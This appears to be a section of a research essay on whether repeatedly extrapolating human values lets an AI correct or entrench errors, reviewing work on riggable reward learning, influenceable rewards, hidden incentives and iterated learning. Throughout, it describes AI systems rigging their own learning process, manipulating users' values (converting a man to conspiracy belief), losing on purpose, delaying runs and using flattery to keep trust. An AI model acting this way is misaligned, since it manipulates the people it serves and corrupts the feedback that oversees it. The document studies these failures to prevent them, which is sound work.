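Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data people produce there never contradict the model. An institution can easily check for stability by refitting the model and seeing whether it changes. Finding out whether a different model would have done better is harder, because nobody has data from people living under it. They also distinguish getting a good fit by learning what people are like from getting one by steering people towards what the model predicts.

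Some unique stable points are as bad as possible by the institution's own standard. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains an example in which refitting reliably converges to the point with the greatest loss if ε lies between half the limit γ/β and the limit itself. In a similar case, an AI sets the size of a public programme, θ, between 0 and 1. The programme's benefit is yθ, where y is how much people value it, and it costs θ²/2. For any given y, the best size is θ = y. But people value the programme more when they have more of it, with y = 0.75θ. Starting from full size, the AI cuts it to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and so on towards zero. Each cut is the best choice given how much people value the programme at the time, but the net benefit falls from 0.25 towards 0.

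Choosing the size that scores best after people have reacted would keep the programme at 1 but, as with the biased coin, the score would be high only because the programme made people want it. When people are not very sensitive, the choice between a stable point and a best-scoring one matters less, because all such points then lie close together, as Perdomo and colleagues prove.

Accurate prediction doesn't show that a result is good either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always predict social outcomes accurately, whatever effect the forecasts have, even if people's responses to them are discontinuous. But the same forecasts can also have the worst possible loss. An AI could therefore correctly predict every time what people would want after it acted, and still lead them to the outcome with the worst loss.

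In the one-line example, people untouched by the AI would hold 1, but the loop settles at 2 and comfortably meets the convergence condition. With ε at 0.9, the loop still meets the condition and settles at 10. Further runs give the same answer, and the people sincerely hold it. They may have moved this far from 1 because they learned something by living with the AI's decisions, or because those decisions shaped their values without teaching them anything. The loop would converge the same way in either case.

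## Telling people's own change from change the AI caused

Suppose an AI ends ageing, and the next extrapolation of people's values finds that they want fewer children than before. If they came to this view by living without ageing and thinking about it, the AI has learned something about them. If the AI spent the years between extrapolations encouraging small families because they are easier to provide for, the result reflects the AI's own influence. Much of the dispute over repeated extrapolation is about whether anyone can tell these cases apart, since people could give the same answers in both.

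Researchers have determined fairly precisely when an AI can influence what it learns about people's values, and when it would benefit from doing so. They have found it much harder to determine which influence is legitimate.

### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns its goal while already acting on it. In its example, a child choosing between banking and medicine can ask only one parent and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Banking is easier to do well in, so the child scores 10 with a banker's goal and 1 with a doctor's.

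A learning process is riggable if the learner's actions can change its expected result, which is the average of the goals it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. If the learner's actions can't change that average, the process is unriggable. A process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the world, which the learner's actions can reveal but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

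| What the child knows about the parents | What asking one of them does | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Reveals which career they agree on | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | Gives an even chance of each career | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Lets the child pick the career | Riggable |

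In the middle case, the child can't improve the odds of becoming a banker. But if the mother would in fact say banker and the father doctor, which parent the child asks still decides the career.

That remaining influence can do damage. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can arrange to swap the goals, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Both goals remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, an AI with this kind of influence couldn't make people more likely overall to favour a demanding plan, but it could arrange for them to favour the plan only when it was easy to carry out.

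A riggable learning process can lead an agent to accept a certain loss under every goal it might learn. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and the child loses a point for asking the mother, whichever goal it ends up with. The child still asks her, because the banker goal earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and the doctor goal earns only 1, even though losing the point is worse under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, but that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the possible goals makes the best policy accept one.

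They also trained simulated agents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move lowered the score by 0.1. One agent had the ordinary learning process, and the other had the fixed goal of doing whatever the mother would say. When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent learned never to ask. Until it asked, its goal counted as half banker and half doctor, so it went straight for the money and scored 4.9 under that goal. By the mother's standard it scored −0.1, while the other agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When each parent was equally likely to say either thing, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to score 5.2 but scored 2.45 by the mother's standard, against 5.0 for the other agent. An AI that could choose when to repeat an extrapolation would have the same reason to delay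 a run if it expected the result to lower its score.

### What the conditions would guarantee, and their price

In the example x → μ + εx, the AI acts on each result automatically. If it could instead act on some other number, a, the next result would be μ + εa. This depends on a unless ε is 0, so any loop of this form is riggable if the AI's actions move people's extrapolated values. But an AI that carried out each result without looking ahead would have no reason to rig the loop. The danger comes when it also tries to score well on the results of later runs.

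If the process were unriggable, the AI would gain nothing by pushing later results in one direction, but the results could still wander. Suppose people's values move one unit up or down at random between runs, and nothing the AI does affects the odds. This process is unriggable, yet after 100 runs the result will typically be about 10 units from where it started.

Uninfluenceability would make repeated runs much stronger evidence. Two results could differ only because the AI had learned more about the same facts, so each later run would improve on the earlier ones or at least add to them.

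Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an AI must pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope in an hour, it can write the goal itself. If it must instead pursue the goal someone would have written if nobody had switched the AI on, it can still write in the envelope, but that doesn't change what would have been written without it. The equivalent for value extrapolation is what people would have come to want if the AI had never acted. Unlike a stored record, this includes any growth they would have managed on their own.

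The AI would then have to work out a history that never happened, and its guess would become less certain with every decade. It would also have to disregard what people learned from living without ageing, except where they would have learned it anyway. The largest drawback is reduced human control. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process which humans can modify while it is in use will "almost certainly be riggable", so the designers must settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Yudkowsky's renormalization lets people's extrapolated wishes rewrite the procedure, which is a modification of this kind. A designer would have to give up either unriggability or this kind of modification, or look for the compromise that the paper leaves to later research, a process that is almost unriggable and easier to change.

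### Eight ways to score an AI when values move

The child's answer comes from parents whose opinions don't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose values change with what the AI does. In a standard decision problem, each action leads to a new state of the world and earns a reward under a fixed rule. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the AI, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward rule, R_θ. Two rules can give the same action different rewards, and the problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best under every rule the person could come to have.

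Their example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a believer who rates further exposure at 100, and he returns to his natural state if it stops. If the AI scores each step by Bob's values at the time, its totals after one, two and three steps of exposure are −100, 0 and 100. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob and keep him a believer.

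Even if the converted Bob's ratings shouldn't count, we can't tell that from the numbers alone, because they would also fit a man who dreads exercise until he takes it up. Many people would welcome an AI that got him started. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem may not be enough to determine whose judgement to trust. They then compare eight definitions of what the AI should aim for.

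| Definition | Whose values score the AI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Gives the AI a free hand, since earlier values don't count |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early values, or leave the person miserable |
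| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves the course of their values as it would have been | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the moment, with no planning ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards influence that pays at once |
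| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it, and the AI can still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold, all of which must rate the AI's conduct at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Scoring the AI by people's initial values means it can't change the scoring by changing their values, but it can still serve them badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. The initial-values rule can also preserve influence that someone else exerted earlier. If Bob is already a believer when the AI learns his values, the AI will keep him one, and if it later asks him again, he may repeat that he wants more. Carroll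 and colleagues conclude that periodic retraining wouldn't necessarily undo the lock-in, which weakens the hope that repeated runs will correct a bad start.

They list CEV under privileged reward, which fits a single extrapolation that the AI treats as correct from then on. Repeated runs on the living population are closer to real-time reward, because in each period the AI answers to people as they are at the time. If it plans across several runs, it has the same reason to change people as it had to change Bob.

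Adjusting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably help. Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it would make a news service choose clickbait, which attracts readers at once but loses their trust later. Longer planning removes the reason for clickbait but gives the AI time to benefit from slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two possible sets of values, real-time scoring over a long enough period rewards influence whenever the changed person would give a sufficiently higher average score.

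ParetoUD is their own attempt to permit good influence without specifying which influence is good. It gives a veto to every self that a person could become, including selves that only manipulation could produce. A more powerful AI could turn people into more kinds of person, so it would face more vetoes. If an AI could turn people into almost anything, the rule might permit nothing.

These small invented cases show that each definition can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI already knows people's values and how they change, so better models of people wouldn't remove the difficulty. A ninth definition might still work, though the eight they tried cover most of the obvious choices of whose values to count.

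### Training that selects for influence

A learner can come to change its users even if nobody asked it to and its score ignores the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one, an agent repeatedly plays a game where cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next turn. The agent's training counts only the present turn, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

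The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations often cooperated. Each agent's reward depended only on the present turn, but agents that happened to invest in their own future had better scores when it was time to copy the best. Q-learning, a common training method, sometimes produced the same behaviour without copying. In three of five experiments, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

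The remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This brought cooperation down close to its usual level, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

They also simulated a news service in which showing users a topic always made them more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Each of the 20 trials compared ordinary training with population-based training, which used 20 learners and copied the best every ten steps. With copying, the service predicted clicks better and learned faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Compared with ordinary training, copying was associated with less change in users among learners below 60% accuracy and more change among those above it, so only fairly accurate learners found the extra gain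 from changing users. Rotating the learners didn't solve the problem in this simulation.

The simulated users were built to change, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real people change. It does show that selecting among learners can increase the change even when each learner is short-sighted. Designers of repeated extrapolation might well select in this way, by trying several methods and keeping the ones whose predictions best matched the next population. That would favour methods that had changed the population to fit their predictions.

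### Removing the motive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change how the AI scores its options and leave its surroundings unchanged. They call part of the world "delicate", such as a person's political beliefs, if designers can't easily say what they want it to be like and deliberate interference could easily damage it. The designer chooses some default behaviour for the AI and estimates how the delicate part would develop under it. The AI then scores every option as if the delicate part had developed that way, so the score excludes any benefit from changing that part.

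In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short way as if the person were still blocking it, so it has no reason to push them and goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

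They then applied the method to the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as something the system could try to influence. Over 100 repetitions, three versions of the method slowed but did not stop the change in interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a service that chose articles at random changed users' interests somewhat, because any exposure increased interest. An accurate service changed them more because it kept showing users the same topics.

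Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad. They call this condition stability, which is different from the stable points of repeated refitting, and say it is hard to prove. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. That reason would weaken if one AI replaced many of those influences.

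An AI that extrapolated people's values could treat those values as delicate, so that it would gain nothing by making people easier to please. This would answer much of the worry about rigging. But the next run would still start from people the AI's actions had changed. Without the motive, the AI would no longer look for the actions that change people most, which might make ε smaller but wouldn't bring it to 0.

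### Governing how preferences change

If some influence is unavoidable, designers can try to limit it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, so an AI that people use constantly will shape what they want whatever its designers intend. Kanwal and Tran build on the model of Carroll and colleagues by adding five constraints, called meta-preferences, each of which leaves something for the designers to decide.

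| Constraint | What it requires | What somebody must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | A person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | How much conflict is too much |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person wouldn't much prefer a different course | When the end is, and which parts of the course count |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | The baseline, and the limits |
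| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't increase | What evidence settles a fact |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what people want, the more it keeps their options open | Which options matter |

A badly manipulated person would pass some of these tests, since they might have no inner conflict and no regrets. Bounded influence is the main condition that excludes such cases. It compares a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the difference at each step and the sum of the differences over time. Kanwal and Tran say the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Like a cap on the steps in each run, the limit would hold over many runs only if the baseline stayed fixed.

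*Constructive Alignment* deals mainly with one person and one AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in July 2026, extends the idea to groups. Each simulated user has a personal assistant that keeps a model of the user's values. At every step, the model moves part of the way towards the user's current values, at rate λ, and the assistant pulls the user towards its model with strength α. Users also learn from their surroundings at rate w, which moves them towards the values that best fit current conditions.

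Suppose conditions keep changing, so the best-fitting values move by v at each step. If we leave out the influence of neighbours and random variation, the equations imply that users end up trailing these values by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the lag is 0.1 without an assistant and 0.3 with one for which α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1. The assistant triples the lag even though it contributes only a slightly old copy of the user's own values.

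This kind of influence delays change in users' values, and it would be very hard to find by comparing runs. Once the lag has built up, users' values move by v at each step with or without the assistant, so both series of results would show the same steady change. Users may not notice the delay either, because the paper assumes they rely on the assistant more when its model matches their values. A close match keeps use high even when both the model and the values no longer fit the users' surroundings, which the paper calls a "trust trap".

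### Looking for a neutral test

That lag counts as a harm only if the best-fitting values are the ones people should have. The DeepMind paper explicitly makes no such ethical claim, and it notes that resisting a social process can be a moral duty. Other proposals for separating legitimate from illegitimate change also need such a standard.

A comparison with what would have happened without the AI can, in principle, show what the AI caused. It doesn't show whether the AI's influence was bad, since a good teacher also makes people different from what they would have been. Kanwal and Tran accept that this no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Judging by motive can also fail to separate good influence from bad, since the teacher intends to change the pupil, while a news service might radicalise a reader as a side effect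 of showing interesting articles.

Epistemic integrity comes closest to a neutral test, because people with very different values can often agree that a belief is false. If an AI lied to people before a run, designers could discount the result without first deciding what people ought to want. But a novel like the one Carlsmith imagines could change someone a lot without giving them any false beliefs. Epistemic integrity covers only factual error, and Kanwal and Tran deliberately exclude moral disagreement from it. They conclude that alignment remains underdetermined once a model lets preferences change, until someone says which changes count as improvements.

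Better data on people's choices wouldn't supply that judgement. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, want AI systems to follow changes of mind that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness. They find that choices alone are a poor guide to how or why someone changed.

Precise definitions can't supply it either, as the example of the child's two parents shows. The process in the middle row of the first table is influenceable because no rule determines which career is right when the parents disagree. If the mother's answer decides, asking her becomes a way to learn which career is right. An uninfluenceable extrapolation would likewise need a rule, fixed beforehand, for cases where people the AI has left alone would want one thing and people who have lived with it want another. Writing that rule would already require deciding which changes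 count.

A rule can meet the formal condition without being sensible. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one. In the child's case, one such uninfluenceable process sets the goal to an equal mixture of the two careers when the parents disagree, and to one and a half parts banker minus half a part doctor when both say banker. A child who hears "banker" from one parent averages these two goals and gets a banker's goal, exactly as before, and would still ask whichever parent was easier to reach.

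Designers could still do without a neutral test if people with different values agreed on enough cases. Most would probably reject a change that depended on lies, threats or drugs given in secret, and accept one that came from learning to read. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a related reason, which is that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when people change. An AI could use such agreement to rule out the worst results. This agreement would help much less with the ageless population that wants fewer children, where nobody lied and people might disagree about whether the AI's encouragement had taught them anything.

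## Whether later runs correct earlier errors or pass them on

An extrapolation of people's values will almost certainly contain mistakes, and the chance to correct them is one of the main reasons to run it again. But the second run is based on people who have lived with the result of the first. If the AI misread them and treated them for ten years as if the misreading were true, they may have grown to fit it. The second run would then repeat the mistake, with stronger evidence for it.

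### Four kinds of error

How much a new run helps depends on where the error came from.

| Error | Example | What a new run can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random misreading | By chance, the AI's model of people exaggerates how much they fear death | Reduce it, because the next misreading will probably be different |
| Constant bias in the method | The method always gives too much weight to people who express themselves well | Nothing, until someone changes the method |
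| Bias that acting on the result plants in people | People come to fear death more because the AI treats them as if they did | Reduce it as far as people have recovered in the meantime |
| Irreversible action | The AI lets a language die out after wrongly concluding that nobody cared about it | Perhaps recognise the mistake, but not repair it |

Random misreadings average out. If each run is typically off by 0.1 in a random direction, the average of 25 independent runs is typically off by only 0.02. But a constant bias of 0.1 is still 0.1 after 25 runs, and because the runs agree, the answer looks more reliable than it is. Most real errors would probably fall between these extremes, since runs that use the same method on nearly the same people tend to make the same mistakes.

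Whether later runs correct earlier errors matters most for irreversible actions, which the AI has to get right the first time. A designer could require three runs in a row to recommend such an action. If each run had an independent 10% chance of recommending it wrongly, all three would do so only one time in a thousand. If the mistake came from a bias that all three runs shared, they would all make it about one time in ten, and the extra runs would hardly help.

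### How a small bias builds up

A simple recursion illustrates how errors pass from run to run, though it doesn't describe any real system:

next error = ρ × last error + b

ρ is the share of the last error that reaches the next run through the people it has influenced, and b is the new bias that the method adds in each run. The example uses b = 0.1 and starts with no error.

| ρ | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 5 | Run 20 | Settles at |
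|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.00 | never; it grows by 0.1 a run |

The recursion has the same form as x → μ + εx, so the error settles at b/(1 − ρ) whenever 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

Later runs can therefore correct a bad start without ever reaching the right answer. With ρ at 0.5, a first error of 1 falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 as it approaches 0.2. With ρ at 0.9, the same first error stays at 1, and a perfect first run would be followed by steadily worse ones. Halving b would halve the final error, and so would lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.8. A designer who can't find the bias in a method may still be able to lower the final error by reducing how much of each run's error carries into the next.

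Random errors build up much more slowly than a constant bias because they partly cancel. If b is a random error of typical size 0.1, the typical accumulated error settles at about 0.12 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.23 for ρ = 0.9. With ρ = 1, it still grows without limit, but after 100 runs it is typically about 1, compared with 10 for a constant bias of 0.1.

### When each learner learns from the last

Cognitive scientists have studied an extreme case, called iterated learning, in which each person learns only from the person before. The first person sees some examples, such as sentences of a language, works out a rule that could have produced them, and makes new examples for the second person, who does the same for the third. The linguist Simon Kirby introduced the model to study how languages change.

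*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes such a chain when every learner follows Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with the same prior, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any examples. The learner then multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how likely that hypothesis makes the examples, and picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to the results. The paper proves that after many generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

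The first step of the proof is to show that a chain that has reached the prior stays there. Let p(h) be the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and p(d|h) the probability that someone who holds h produces the examples d. If the current learner holds each h with probability p(h), the examples d appear with probability p(d) = Σ p(d|h)p(h), summed over the hypotheses. The next learner, on seeing d, picks h with probability p(d|h)p(h)/p(d). Multiplying this by p(d) and summing over d gives p(h), because the probabilities p(d|h) for a fixed h add up to 1. The second step is a standard result about random processes, which says that the chain reaches the prior from any start as long as it can't become stuck. Griffiths and Kalish's intuitive explanation is that the first examples enter the chain once, while the prior affects every generation.

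They work through a case with two languages in which the learners' prior gives language A 60%, each learner sees one example, half of all examples fit both languages equally well, and speakers make an error 5% of the time. By their formulas, if the first learner speaks A, the next three speak A with probabilities of 76%, 66% and 63%. If the first speaks B, the probabilities of speaking A are 36%, 50% and 56%. By the fourth learner, the starting language makes little difference. Giving each learner more examples slows this convergence but doesn't change the probabilities the chain settles on.

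In the same example, if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random, any prior preference for A between 50% and 95% leads to about 95% of later learners speaking A. Even a very slight bias can therefore spread to almost the whole chain. An AI that always acted on its single best reading of people might exaggerate its assumptions in a similar way.

People in experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. Psychologists trained 288 students, in chains of nine, to predict the height of one bar from the width of another, and used each student's test answers to train the next. The first student in each chain saw heights that rose with width, fell with width, followed a U-shape or were matched to widths at random. Yet 28 of the 32 chains ended with height rising in a straight line with width, the relationship that earlier studies had suggested people expect.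 Three ended with a falling line, and one hadn't settled.

*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reports that people who passed an invented language along a similar chain gradually removed its unpredictable variation, though each person had only a weak bias against it. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* applied the method to systems of colour names. Both studies used small tasks with artificial material, and nobody has shown that moral views change in the same way when people pass them on.

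The theorem also depends on assumptions about the learners and whom they learn from. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* notes that using a chain to measure people's biases works only if all the learners share them. When learners differ, simulations show that those with the most extreme biases can distort the whole chain, so that its final result matches neither the average bias nor any individual's. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that the outcome depends on more than the prior when learners learn from several others instead of one.

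### When an extrapolating system would do the same

In a repeated extrapolation, the AI's method serves as the learner and the people it has influenced serve as the examples. The method's prior includes everything it assumes about how people reflect and what counts as wiser. If people's views came entirely from the AI's last result, the results of a long series of runs could end up expressing only those assumptions.

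People also learn from their own lives. To see how much this helps, suppose 1 represents what people would want if the AI had never influenced them, and 0 represents the method's built-in assumption. Each run's result is 90% what the AI finds in people and 10% that assumption.

| Share of people's views that comes from the last result | ρ | Where the results settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 |
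| 50% | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0 |

In the last row, the method takes 90% of its answer from people every time, yet its final answer is just its own assumption. This is the earlier recursion with b = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, whose error settled at 1.0. The results are fairly good if people keep at least half of their views independent of the AI.

Independent evidence has a similar effect in experiments. In chains where learners also saw data from the world, those who passed on only examples did no better than people learning alone, but those who passed on complete theories eventually found the right rule. This suggests that a run should leave its successor a full account of what it found and how uncertain it was. Otherwise the next run can learn only from the altered population.

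*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) studies how to keep a chain of learners from losing what it started with. It cites an earlier finding that a chain with fixed-length training sessions stops learning anything new after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The paper's training scheme keeps the prior from moving learners through all the hypotheses, but it can't guarantee that the hypotheses keep their original weights.

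Machines that learn from each other's output show related effects. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* compares systems that describe and redraw each other's pictures with people who retell stories in a chain. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* applies iterated learning to a loop in which an algorithm's output affects people's behaviour, which then affects the next version of the algorithm. This loop is more like repeated extrapolation.

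It isn't clear that the theorem covers such systems. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the same dynamics appear in learners that aren't Bayesian, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough to cause them. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. But it also uses chains to infer what a language model assumes, and designers could try the same with an extrapolation method by repeatedly feeding it simulated people built from its own last result. If every starting population led to the same final result, that result would probably reflect the method.

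### An assistant that pulls on the values it measures

People do keep learning from the world in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero on assistants that pull users towards a slightly old copy of their own values. Write V for the user's values, M for the assistant's model of them and E for the values that best fit current conditions. The rates of change are

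dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

where, as before, α is the assistant's pull, w the users' rate of learning and λ the assistant's rate of updating.

If conditions change at a steady speed v, then V and M eventually move at that speed too, each some distance behind E. The second equation then gives V − M = v/λ. Putting this into the first gives the earlier formula for users' lag, and another for the model's:

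E − V = v(α + λ)/(λw)

E − M = v(α + λ + w)/(λw)

so the assistant's model trails the user, who trails the conditions. With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the equations give the following distances.

| Setting | Users behind conditions | Assistant's model behind conditions | Model behind users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull (α = 0) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Default | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
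| Faster updating (λ = 0.5) | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Stronger pull (α = 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The paper's simulations let conditions wander at random instead of moving steadily, so they needn't produce exactly these distances.

The pull has no effect on how far the assistant's model is behind the users, and the paper uses this to prove that a stronger pull always makes matters worse. Users rely on their assistant with a probability P that depends only on this distance, so in the long run the pull doesn't affect P either. The total error is the user's squared distance from conditions, weighted by 1 − P, plus the model's squared distance, weighted by P. Its slope as α rises is

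2v²/(λw)² × [(α + λ) + Pw]

and every term in this is positive. The error is therefore lowest as α approaches zero.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumption that the assistant adds no knowledge of its own. A real assistant might know things about current conditions that its user doesn't. The proof shows only that influence does harm when it is based on an out-of-date record.

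### Slow recovery and continued trust

The simulations add sudden changes for 1,000 users, each with an assistant, whose values vary along 60 dimensions. The team shifted the best-fitting values by 0.8 and counted the steps until users regained 90% of their earlier utility, which falls as their values move away from E. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. Faster updating removed much of the delay.

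In a further simulation, the shift was 1.5 and came at step 30 of 150. Users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α at 0.5 were still far behind at the end. The paper describes the second group as trapped, but its own stability proof shows that the effects of a shock die out eventually for any positive settings. With the default value of w, its equations imply these recovery times, leaving out ordinary drift:

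| α | λ | Steps to close half the distance | Distance left after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 14 | under 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 27 | 5% |

The strongly influenced users are recovering, but too slowly for a short simulation to show, and another large shock might well arrive before they finish.

A stronger pull also weakens the signal that would lead users to rely less on their assistants. With a shock of 1.5, the equations and the default sensitivity to mismatch imply that reliance falls to about 72% when α is 0.1, because users move ahead of their assistants and notice the mismatch. When α is 0.5, reliance never falls below about 94%, because the assistants hold users so close to the old values that little mismatch appears. The paper adds that flattery would weaken the signal further by making the mismatch seem smaller than it is.

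An AI that judged its extrapolations by whether people recognised themselves in them could be misled in the same way. People's agreement would show that their views were close to the AI's, but both could be far from what either would reach with better information.

The paper proposes weakening the pull whenever users are far from the best-fitting values and restoring it once they have caught up. In simulation, this works only if the assistant also updates faster during the change. Otherwise its model stays near the old values and draws users back toward them when the pull returns. Both adjustments require the assistant to know how far users are from the best-fitting values. The paper accepts that a real system would need a substitute signal for this. The problem is worse for value extrapolation, because an AI that knew the right values wouldn't need to extrapolate them.

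### From delay to lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which values stop changing because the systems around people hold them in place. In this model, an assistant that keeps updating only delays change, and the delay disappears if conditions stop changing. An assistant that never updates (λ = 0) has a lasting effect. With the other settings at their defaults, if conditions stop changing, users' values settle two-thirds of the way from the best-fitting values to the assistant's old record. If conditions keep changing, users' values follow at only a third of the speed and fall further behind at every step.

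Fixed values chosen by a developer also have a lasting effect, even on an assistant that updates. In the paper's extension, the developer's values pull on the assistant's model, which pulls on the user. If the developer's values pull on the model as strongly as the user does, and the other settings keep their defaults, the user ends up halfway between the best-fitting values and the developer's. This bias remains however often the assistant consults the user. Any constant bias in an extrapolation method would behave similarly if the AI acted on it.

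The delay also grows when people learn about the world through the AI. In the equations, if half of what users learn about their surroundings comes through the assistant's model, their distance from conditions rises from 0.08 to 0.18. As that share approaches 100%, the distance grows without limit. People then have almost no independent evidence left, and under that condition a chain of learners converges to its prior.

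In another extension, institutions respond to the people living under them, so E itself moves partly towards users' average values. The speed at which conditions change becomes

v/[1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

where κ is how quickly institutions respond and v is now the speed of outside changes, such as new technology. If κ is 0.05 and the rest are defaults, conditions would change at half the outside speed without any pull, at a third with the default pull and at a seventh with α at 0.5. The paper calls this "double stagnation". It would be hard to notice from inside. With the default pull, users would be only 0.027 behind their institutions, instead of 0.08, because the institutions would have slowed down as well.

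Talking to each other wouldn't help people in this model if they all faced the same conditions. Social influence moves them towards one another, but the pushes cancel out across the population, so their average stays just as far behind. Social influence can also do harm when groups need different values. Suppose one group's best-fitting value is 1 and the other's is −1. If the two influence each other as strongly as each learns from its own surroundings, they end up at 0.33 and −0.33. If a few well-connected people have assistants with out-of-date models, the delay spreads beyond their share of the population. In an ordinary random network, locking 10% of users into an old model worsens everyone's tracking by about 10%, but the damage is greater when a few members are very well connected.

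Assistants can also drift from their users by learning from each other. The paper simulates two people who have no contact but whose assistants exchange data, and the assistants' models converge faster than they follow the people. Similarly, AIs that checked their extrapolations against one another could come to agree more while describing people less accurately.

### What the model leaves out

The assistants in this model estimate what people value now, not what they would want after learning more and reflecting longer, so the model covers the feedback loop without the extrapolation. An extrapolating AI might anticipate a change in conditions and adjust before people did, which could shorten the delay. It could also predict wrongly and pull people towards values that would never have suited them.

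The model also assumes that the environment is correct, so moving towards E always counts as an improvement. The paper gives the erosion of human rights as an example of a change that people might do better to resist, in which case a strong pull towards older values could be a protection.

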